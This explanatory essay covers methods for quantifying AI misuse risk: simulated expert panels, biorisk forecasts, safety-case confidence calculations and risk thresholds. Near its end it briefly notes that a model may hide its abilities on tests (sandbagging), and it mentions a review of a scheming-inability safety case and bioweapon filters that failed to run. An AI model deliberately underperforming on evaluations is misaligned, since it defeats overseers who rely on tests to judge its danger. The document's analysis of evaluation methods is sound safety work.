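In December 2025 the team published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues), with nine risk models covering attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, they ran a modified Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer alone, learn what the others think and why, and then answer again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part. The scenario had ten parts and the benchmarks five levels of difficulty, so a full set of answers required 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason.

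Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken a great deal of expert time, so for the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts' numbers became inputs to the estimates of harm.

The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. Their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the panel's on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the panel's, by as much as 70 per cent.

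Close agreement on probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on total risk. If the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human experts' figures, their total would be one-eighth as large even with the same chance of success. In the study, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. The simulated experts were also less uncertain. As the imagined AI became more capable, the human experts' ranges stretched further towards extreme losses, but the simulated experts' ranges did not.

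In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than with none. In the other two, it was lower. The simulated experts sometimes argued that AI tools would get in an attacker's way, but Murray and colleagues think that part of the fall came from how the simulated experts stated their ranges. For quantities, the average depends on the lowest and highest plausible values as well as the best guess:

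$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{best guess} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose the original estimate of damage per attack has a best guess of 1 million dollars and a range from 0 to 5 million, with a mean of 1.5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but gives a symmetric range of 0.5 to 1.5 million, the mean drops by a third, to 1 million, though nobody has given a reason to expect less damage.

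The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task than for an easier one, although the instructions specified that the imagined AI could do both. Human experts made similar mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently without taking that value into account.

The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now. They hope publishing the figures will show experts where they disagree. The same caution applies to comparisons between scenarios, since a difference between any two of the eight simulated ones could come from the width of the ranges. The label "state of the art" in the results is out of date, because much more capable models have appeared since autumn 2025.

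### What the validation tests checked

SaferAI's researchers tested the simulated experts in several ways before relying on them. The tests differ in what the answers had to match.

| Test of the simulated experts | What their answers had to match |
|---|---|
| Predict how hard Cybench puzzles are from their descriptions | Human teams' recorded solving times |
| Estimate risk as the hardest solvable puzzle gets harder | The expectation that risk should rise |
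| Estimate risk for stronger attackers or defenders | The expected direction of change |
| Answer the pilot study's questions | The answers of the two human groups |
| Estimate the same risk from two different benchmarks | Each other |

Only the first test used an outcome that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, and that outcome was how long a puzzle took, not how much harm an attack caused. In the fourth test, the simulated experts agreed closely with one of the two human groups, but the groups disagreed with each other. The result therefore shows that the simulated experts gave answers some specialists would give, not that those specialists were right. In the last test, the pairs of estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, but an estimator that always answered "30 per cent" would have done better because its paired estimates would have been identical.

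The team also tested a human reviewer by changing three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario and inventing reasons for the new values. The reviewer objected to all three. This is good evidence that the reviewer was reading carefully and could spot large errors, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were accurate.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) put panels of simulated experts through harder tests. Fritz also worked on the December study, so the two studies are not fully independent. The panels predicted one AI agent's hidden results on a cybersecurity benchmark from the other agents' results. On three benchmarks, panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The predictions were also well calibrated,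 but the panellists' ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

This tests accuracy against outcomes, but the outcomes are again benchmark results. Predicting one score from other scores is a different skill from predicting what criminals will do with a model that has a certain score. Lorenz and Fritz accept this, and treat benchmark accuracy as necessary for a reliable estimator but not as proof that its estimates of harm are right, because nobody can observe the true values of the quantities in the risk models.

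Lorenz and Fritz also found a misunderstanding that ordinary agreement tests could miss. The briefing for the ransomware scenario listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of 550,000 dollars. The question was about the size of the payment when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 165,000 dollars, the product of the two figures. That is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz stated explicitly that the question covered only victims who pay, most of the gap between the simulated and human panels disappeared.

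They also found that five simulated experts are much less independent than five people. After seeing a summary of the panel's answers, different invented experts running on the same model typically differed by half a percentage point, while the same invented expert running on different models differed by 4.4 points. The eight simulated scenarios in the December study all used one model, so the narrow spread of answers mostly reflects the consistency of that model's answers.

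Better checks are possible. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. They also note that one of their risk models predicts a large rise in certain ransomware attacks once AI can solve every task in a second benchmark, BountyBench. Security companies should be able to detect a rise that large. Its absence would count against the model, although better defences could also explain it.

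### Asking about the damage directly

A simpler approach would be to show experts a new AI model and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. The experts could then use everything known about the model instead of a benchmark score, and allow for reactions that the multiplication leaves out. In the invented case, a success rate of 8 per cent might make the crime so profitable that the number of attackers doubles, raising the expected damage from 32 million dollars to 64 million. Or firms might improve their defences until the rate fell back to 6 per cent, which would reduce the expected damage to 24 million. SaferAI's risk models hold defences fixed and don't link the number of attackers to their chance of success.

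Agreement on the narrow questions can also be misleading. If experts accept every input but would give very different totals, they must disagree about how to combine the inputs. That is their most important disagreement, and it is hidden when the organisers' formula does the combining.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to think about, and that experts asked about total damage may each imagine a different scenario. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. But the researchers acknowledge in their methodology paper that people who estimate a total can draw on knowledge that a detailed model misses. The team has not yet compared the two approaches, mainly because it lacked expert time and money, and would like to use both.

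The reply is convincing about the sources of risk but less convincing about its size. Organisers could compare the two approaches without waiting for a catastrophe. One panel could estimate the parts and another the total for a loss that insurers will report within a year, and the organisers could see which panel came closer.

### When a model passes the test

The best-known estimates of AI's effect on biological risk come from asking people directly how likely the harm is. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

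They then asked for *conditional forecasts*, which give the chance of an event if something else happens first. One condition was that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work in early 2026, and this raised the median expert's forecast to 1.5 per cent. Most participants didn't expect AI to do so well until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

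TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that recent progress could mean human-caused pandemics were "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". The figure comes from dividing 1.5 by 0.3, but both numbers are forecasts for 2028, not estimates of the risk in 2024 or 2025.

The 0.3 per cent also already allows for the possibility that AI passes the test. Write $E$ for the epidemic and $C$ for the test result. For any consistent forecaster,

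$$P(E) = P(E \mid C)\,P(C) + P(E \mid \text{not } C)\,\big(1-P(C)\big)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives the epidemic a 0.3 per cent chance overall and a 1.5 per cent chance if AI passes, and thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of passing. The forecaster must then give the epidemic about a 0.17 per cent chance if AI doesn't pass. The forecaster can't think a pass more than 20 per cent likely, because 20 per cent of 1.5 per cent is already 0.3 per cent. (The formula applies to one person's forecasts, so the medians of a group need not obey it exactly.) After learning that AI has passed, the forecaster should raise the estimate fivefold. But this is partly like a doctor raising the probability of an illness after a positive test, when the patient may have been ill all along. AI did improve during that year, and the danger may have grown as a result, but the two forecasts don't measure by how much.

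Shortening "1.5 per cent if AI passes" to "1.5 per cent" also assumes that nothing besides the pass affects the risk. The experts may have assumed that any AI able to pass would be good at much else, such as guiding a beginner through practical work. A model that passes without those abilities meets the forecast's condition but not the expectations behind it. Forecasts also depended on safeguards. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

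Later reports omitted more of the conditions. Inside Telecom's *AI Could Be Behind the Next Deadly Pandemic* cited TIME for the claim that AI tools "now allow non-experts to engineer deadly pandemics" and that estimates of the yearly risk had risen fivefold, to 1.5 per cent. It mentioned that regulation could prevent this, but presented a hypothetical test result as an ability that non-experts already had.

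A laboratory trial soon tested one of the intermediate steps. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use the language models of summer 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. The 77 included 30 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, and specialists in biosecurity and virology.

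| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. A trial with so few successes can't rule out a modest benefit from the language models, but only four successes would have been very unlikely if the success rate were 27 per cent. The virologists knew most about the work, yet their estimates were furthest from the result, though the comparison with other groups of forecasters is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

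The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. After they learned the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but this is weak evidence that they became more accurate, because the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results.

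The forecasts in the two surveys were wrong in opposite directions. Experts expected AI to take much longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and forecasters expected models of about that period to help novices far more than they did. The trial shows why a test result is not enough to turn a conditional forecast into a current risk. It doesn't refute the 1.5 per cent forecast, which might depend more on help for people who already have some training, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

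### Are probabilities of catastrophe informative?

Epidemic records would be slow to show whether 0.3 or 1.5 per cent was the better forecast. If both annual forecasts stayed constant, a year without such an epidemic would favour the lower one by a factor of only 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. It would take nearly 250 such years to favour it by 20 to 1, while a single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1.

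The problem is worse for catastrophes caused by AI, since none has ever happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents experts' mean probabilities of catastrophic outcomes. A mean can depend heavily on a few people. If nine experts say 0.1 per cent and a tenth says 50, the mean is about 5 per cent, which none of them believes, while the median is 0.1 per cent. But a median doesn't show how widely forecasts vary. In the survey about the laboratory trial, the median first forecast of an outbreak was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

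Sceptics can reasonably argue that such numbers reflect who is on the panel more than the actual risk. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to specialise in its dangers, so the result can depend largely on who is invited. Repeated rounds of discussion may increase agreement among the panellists without making their estimates more accurate.

Still, some of the disagreement can be tested on events that would come sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk to humanity over the next century. Suppose the worried side gives a 60 per cent chance to some development by 2030 and the sceptical side gives it 10 per cent. If it happens, the worried side has the better record on that question, having given it six times the probability. This matters for the catastrophe forecasts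 only if both sides agreed beforehand that the development would make catastrophe more likely. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population and about losses from cybercrime, which people can check much sooner. A good record on cybercrime is some reason to take a forecaster seriously about catastrophe, though the skill may not carry over.

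Analysts can also describe uncertainty without giving a probability, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed in May 2026. Readers of SaferAI's pilot, for example, would learn more from "The experts disagree about whether solving puzzles makes criminals more capable" than from "40 to 65 per cent". The description also suggests what to investigate next and avoids implying that somebody has measured the probability.

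The best argument for giving numbers anyway is that they make mistakes visible. If the virologists had predicted only that language models would offer "significant help", they could have defended it after almost any result. Because they said 40 per cent, everyone could see that they were wrong, and some forecasters changed their minds about the larger risk. The misunderstanding about ransom payments was also discovered because two panels had written down different amounts.

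Decisions often depend on a number even if nobody states it. In the invented cyber case, suppose a safeguard costs 15 million dollars a year and would keep the attackers' success rate at 5 per cent. It pays for itself if the rate would otherwise rise above 8.75 per cent. Experts who can't justify an exact estimate may still be able to say whether they expect the rate to exceed 8.75 per cent without the safeguard, and why.

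## Safety cases: confidence in an argument and probability of harm

A developer with test results and expert estimates still has to explain why these show that a model is safe to release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Britain introduced the practice after a committee in the 1970s found that fixed workplace rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), describe in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* how the practice later spread to oil platforms, railways and some medical devices.

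A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, which leaves decision-makers unsure how confident to be in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to determine how confident to be in the top claim of a published template by Goemans and colleagues, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template is an *inability* case, meaning an argument that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm.

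### From a test result to the top claim

The top claim rests on two sub-claims. One is that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Each sub-claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest directly on evidence.

One of the narrow claims is that the model did not score above a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of test tasks. The evaluation record settles this, so Barrett and colleagues say its probability can be set to 1. But that certainty applies only to the test result. The case needs further claims to connect the score to what attackers could do, for instance that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

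Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack they haven't thought of, so the second sub-claim depends on monitoring after release. In the researchers' hypothetical example, the company would detect a novel attack within one day, update its safety case within five more and take the model offline within another, for a total of seven days. The researchers separately argue that an attack would cost less than 1 billion dollars in that week, because no past novel attack had cost more in the week after its detection.

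### Soundness and doubts

The researchers examined the case using Assurance 2.0, a framework by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The framework first requires the argument to be sound, meaning that each claim follows from the claims below it and the evidence at the bottom is strong enough. The seven-day claim does not follow from the three time limits alone, because delays between the steps could push the total past a week. The argument therefore needs a "side-claim" that each step starts as soon as the last one ends, and writing it down lets reviewers challenge that specific assumption.

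Reviewers judge evidence by how much it changes their confidence as well as by how confident they end up. If experts were already 90 per cent sure of a claim and a test raises this to 92, the test contributed little. The framework sets no minimum for how large the change must be.

Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. For example, a successful drill is evidence that the company could take its model offline within a day, and a defeater might be evidence that executives ignore the emergency procedure under pressure to keep the system running. Under the framework, the claim counts as unsupported until somebody resolves that doubt, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim.

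Developers have an interest in finding their own systems safe, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders also search for defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns, then checked its logic, searched for counterclaims and weighed the evidence.

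Some doubts always remain, and the framework allows a developer to accept them if the resulting risk is negligible. Barrett and colleagues found it especially hard to judge whether the risk is negligible for novel attacks. If monitoring might miss such an attack, someone has to estimate how likely and how damaging it would be, even though monitoring was needed because nobody could foresee the attack.

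### Combining degrees of belief

Only after these checks does the framework put a number on confidence. Reviewers give each claim at the bottom a degree of belief in light of its evidence, do the same for the side-claims, and work upwards. With $W$ for a side-claim and $S_1,\ldots,S_n$ for the sub-claims, the framework originally offered two methods:

$$\text{product:}\quad P(C) = P(W)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(S_i)$$

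$$\text{sum of doubts:}\quad P(C) \ge 1 - \Big[(1-P(W)) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-P(S_i))\Big]$$

Barrett and colleagues tried both on the seven-day claim, using hypothetical inputs:

| Sub-claim | Belief given the evidence | Belief in its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

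Multiplying the values in the last column together, and then by 0.8 for the side-claim about delays, gives 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the other method gives a lower limit below zero, which counts as zero.

For 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, seven equal inputs would each have to be about 99.3 per cent. In a case with 100 equal inputs, each would have to be 99.95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures, since many of the inputs are opinions about the future, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product. Adding another uncertain claim always lowers the result, even if it makes the case more thorough. Reviewers can adjust the result by hand to compensate, but this makes it harder for others to reproduce.

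The 0.17 does not mean that the company has an 83 per cent chance of missing the deadline. If detection took two days and the update only three, the company could still finish within a week, although the first sub-claim would be false. The three steps may also depend on the same staff and budget, in which case multiplication could give the wrong answer. Barrett and colleagues say that the sum of doubts assumes independence too. However, the lower limit it gives holds however the claims are related. Even a missed deadline would do no harm unless a novel attack happened.

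Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims support the main claim. Their example has three sub-claims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 0.55 |
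| All needed, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All needed, each building on the last | Product of conditional probabilities | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average | 0.85 |
| All address the same concerns | Highest value | 0.90 |
| Independent lines of support for the same claim | One minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a 150-fold difference, so choosing the formula can matter far more than refining the inputs. The third row also uses two extra estimates of how likely each later step is if the earlier ones succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby put the seven-day argument in this row, keeping the multiplication but treating the later figures as conditional on the earlier steps.

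Whether the average is the right figure depends on the main claim. Suppose each of three sub-claims says that a system can cope with a different hazard. If exactly one hazard will occur, and each is equally likely, the chance that the system copes is the average, 0.85. But if the main claim is that the system can cope with all three, confidence in it can't exceed 0.8, the figure for the weakest sub-claim.

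### When the argument might be wrong

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to the confidence of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. But AI safety cases are too new to have such a record, so 95 per cent confidence in one is a degree of belief that nobody has checked against outcomes.

The claim can contain a probability of its own. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the framework's manifesto, gives the example "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines", meaning better than 99.9 per cent. A developer can often raise confidence in a claim by weakening it. For example, reviewers who doubt that a system poses no cyber risk might readily accept that the chance of a billion-dollar loss is below a stated limit.

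Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put the probability in the claim when the aim is to establish a system's reliability, because the argument then has to justify that figure directly. Barrett and colleagues suggest trying this on the cyber case by rewriting its top claim as a limit on the probability of losses above a stated amount.

An invented example shows how such a probability differs from confidence in the argument and from a test score. A model solves 12 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Its developer argues, from this and other evidence, that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling a billion-dollar cyberattack in a given year. Reviewers are 95 per cent confident in the argument. If it is wrong, they would put the chance at 1 in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for combining such figures:

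$$R = P_{\text{ok}}\,R_{\text{ok}} + (1-P_{\text{ok}})\,R_{\text{not ok}}$$

Here $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the probability that the argument is correct, $R_{\text{ok}}$ is the risk if it is, and $R_{\text{not ok}}$ is the risk without the argument. The result is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000, and 5 of those 6 come from the chance that the argument is wrong.

Reading "95 per cent confident that it is safe" as a 5 per cent chance of harm would overstate the risk by a factor of 84, while quoting the developer's 1 in 10,000 would understate it by a factor of six. The formula does not include the 12 per cent, although that figure may have influenced every number in it.

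More testing within the same argument might reduce the developer's figure tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, but this would lower the overall risk only to about 5 in 10,000. Raising confidence in the argument from 95 to 99 per cent instead would lower it to 2 in 10,000. An independent check of the argument's main assumptions could therefore be much more useful than a more precise calculation.

The result also depends heavily on the risk if the argument is wrong:

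| Yearly chance of harm if the argument is wrong | Overall chance | Share due to doubt about the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 6 in 10,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 51 in 10,000 | 98% |
| Certain | 501 in 10,000 | 99.8% |

Ninety-five per cent confidence in a safety argument corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of harm only if harm is certain whenever the argument fails. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety contains a mistake. Barrett and colleagues partly conflate confidence in the argument with confidence in its conclusion. They describe confidence as the degree of belief in the top claim, but then explain zero confidence as a zero probability that the argument adequately supports the claim.

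The risk in the first column is hard to estimate because the argument that would normally justify a figure has failed. Reviewers might use the record of similar systems, if there are any, or what they believed before they read the case.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examined the same problem for global catastrophes in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability "given that their argument is watertight". If the chance that the argument is flawed is much larger than the calculated probability, the estimate is suspect.

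Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk on such risks. Suppose a safety assessment with this result has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a million. The overall risk is then one in a billion. That is tiny but far larger than $10^{-40}$, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. The legal paper concludes that the chance of a flawed assessment mostly determines the ceiling on the collider's risk. In this example the ceiling is 1 in 1,000, a million times higher than the one-in-a-billion estimate.

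It is also hard to estimate a realistic chance of error. The same paper cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. This shows that experts and reviewers miss mistakes, but many statistical errors don't change a paper's conclusion. Journal articles may also be a poor reference class for a safety assessment that several teams have checked.

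### Should anyone put a number on confidence?

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued in *Confidence* for quantifying confidence in claims about whether systems are dependable. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the basic reason in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*: people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

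A developer can use confidence estimates to identify which doubts matter most. In the seven-day argument, one defeater is that past novel attacks went undetected for many weeks, and another is that executives might not follow the shutdown procedure. With the hypothetical inputs, resolving the first would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and resolving the second would raise it to 0.20. Other things being equal, the developer should investigate detection first.

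Supporters also hope that developers can use the numbers to decide when confidence is high enough for the stakes and they can stop. This requires much more accurate numbers than ranking the two doubts does. The ranking could stay the same despite large errors in the inputs, but a rule to stop at 95 per cent works only if that figure is accurate. Barrett and colleagues agree with the framework's creators that its numbers are better suited to comparing arguments than to giving a trusted overall value. Slides from NCC Group (2024), a security company, similarly state that their purpose is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict".

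There are historical examples for and against using numbers to express risk. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number might have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster, however, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets.

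Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods of quantifying confidence and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. For the other three, they found no worked example that they could reproduce or adapt. In one test, they took an argument covering 21 hazards and replaced the good evidence about one hazard with strongly negative evidence. The calculated support for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the figure dropped to 0.08.

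Another method combined confidence that a system had eliminated its known hazards with confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. Someone who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete has no good reason to be 86 per cent sure that the system is safe.

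Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their framework would reject both arguments as unsound before any calculation. Their formula also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so in the second example the result would fall from about 90 per cent to about 0.1. This answers the second example well but the first less completely, because averaging can still hide a weakness mild enough to pass the soundness check. If 19 sub-claims have confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.80, the average is 0.98, but the chance that all 20 are true is at most 0.80.

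A method that avoids known counterexamples can still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method that occasionally gives absurd results might work well in most cases, but they want its supporters to demonstrate this with experiments or historical records. Bloomfield and Rushby's defence consists of reasoning and worked examples, so it doesn't show that claims given 95 per cent confidence are true about 95 per cent of the time. In a study by Diemert and colleagues, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

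Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to test a method for quantifying confidence in a safety argument. Different assessors should reach similar figures for the same argument, and different acceptable arguments for the same system should also produce similar figures. Systems whose arguments receive higher confidence figures should later have fewer accidents. AI developers could run the first two tests now, by giving one safety case to several independent teams and asking other teams to write their own for the same model. The third would need years of incident records from many systems.

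## Test results and risk thresholds

A safety case is supposed to show that a risk is acceptable, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers and regulators mostly set the limit in one of two ways. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept.

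Older industries often use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples, each defined by an event and a unit of exposure. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

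These details are easy to leave out. Koessler and colleagues give the example of an AI company that accepts "a 0.01% increase" in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon using its system. The example doesn't specify a time period, and the increase could be absolute or relative. If the risk is currently 1 in 1,000, adding 0.01 percentage points raises it to 1.1 in 1,000. Increasing it by 0.01 per cent of its current value adds only 1 in 10 million, a thousandth of the first increase.

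### Using one limit to set the other

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they limit what people care about. But AI risk estimates are still very unreliable, and capabilities are easier to measure. The researchers therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and make decisions mainly by those. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate.

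Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. It then builds a risk model, perhaps like SaferAI's, which gives these invented estimates:

| Hardest hacking task the model can do, in hours of skilled human work | Added yearly chance without safeguards | With safeguards that prevent 90% of the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2 in 10,000 | 0.02 in 10,000 |
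| 4 hours | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.08 in 10,000 |
| 16 hours | 3 in 10,000 | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| 64 hours | 12 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |

The company would need the safeguards before releasing a model that can do 16-hour tasks, and should not release one that can do 64-hour tasks even with them. From then on, it can test each new model for these abilities instead of estimating the risk from scratch. If the company thinks the estimates could be five times too low, it should use a limit of 0.2 in 10,000 in the table. It would then need the safeguards for a model that can do four-hour tasks, and they would not be enough for one that can do 16-hour tasks.

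Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies consider this calculation alongside other factors when setting capability thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, they recommend giving them a more direct role.

### From a test score to an acceptable risk

Once the company has set its thresholds, a release decision starts from a test score. Say it tests a new model on 40 hacking tasks that would each take a skilled person 16 hours, and has decided to treat a 50 per cent success rate as a warning sign. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) call such a measurable stand-in for risk a "key risk indicator" in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The model solves 12 tasks, or 30 per cent, so it has not reached the warning level.

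This first conclusion holds only if there are enough tasks and a fixed way of counting successes. With 40 tasks, the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be from 18 to 45 per cent, which is still below the threshold. But if the testers allowed ten attempts at each task, the model might solve 22 of them and cross the threshold. The company should therefore choose the number of attempts, the tools and the time limit before it sees any results.

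Success on a test is easier to interpret than failure, because a model that solves a task can do that task, though real attacks may be harder. As in the safety case for cyber risk, a company that concludes from failure that the model lacks the ability has to show that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. The testers may not have given the model good enough tools, or the model may have hidden what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

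Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated" by August 2026, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer show whether they are slightly or far above the threshold, so the company has to rely on other evidence.

A capable model does not necessarily pose a high risk, because the risk also depends on who uses it, what they try to do and whether the safeguards work. Evidence on safeguards has to cover actual use as well as tests. Anthropic has filters that are meant to stop its models helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters failed to run on those contractor chats for 11 months, until April 2026, so they provided no protection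 there, however well they had done in tests. Anthropic later raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, though not above "low".

The last step is to decide whether the estimated risk is acceptable. This requires a limit, which no test can determine. Someone has to weigh the possible harm against the model's benefits and the cost of further safeguards, and decide how to handle uncertainty. They also have to specify what the limit covers, such as a single model or all models combined. If ten companies each release a model that adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the same disaster, together they add about 1 in 1,000.

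Limits on the *increase* in risk have a similar weakness. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models. They warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. For example, if each release may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest model available, ten successive releases could raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level without any company breaking its rule.

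### How much risk do companies say they accept?

Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, assessed all 12 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

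Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These percentages measure how much of an ideal framework each company had put in writing, not how likely the company is to prevent a disaster or how well it follows its own policy. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective and that they checked for commitments without judging their quality. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a company could lose points for choosing a different but sensible approach.

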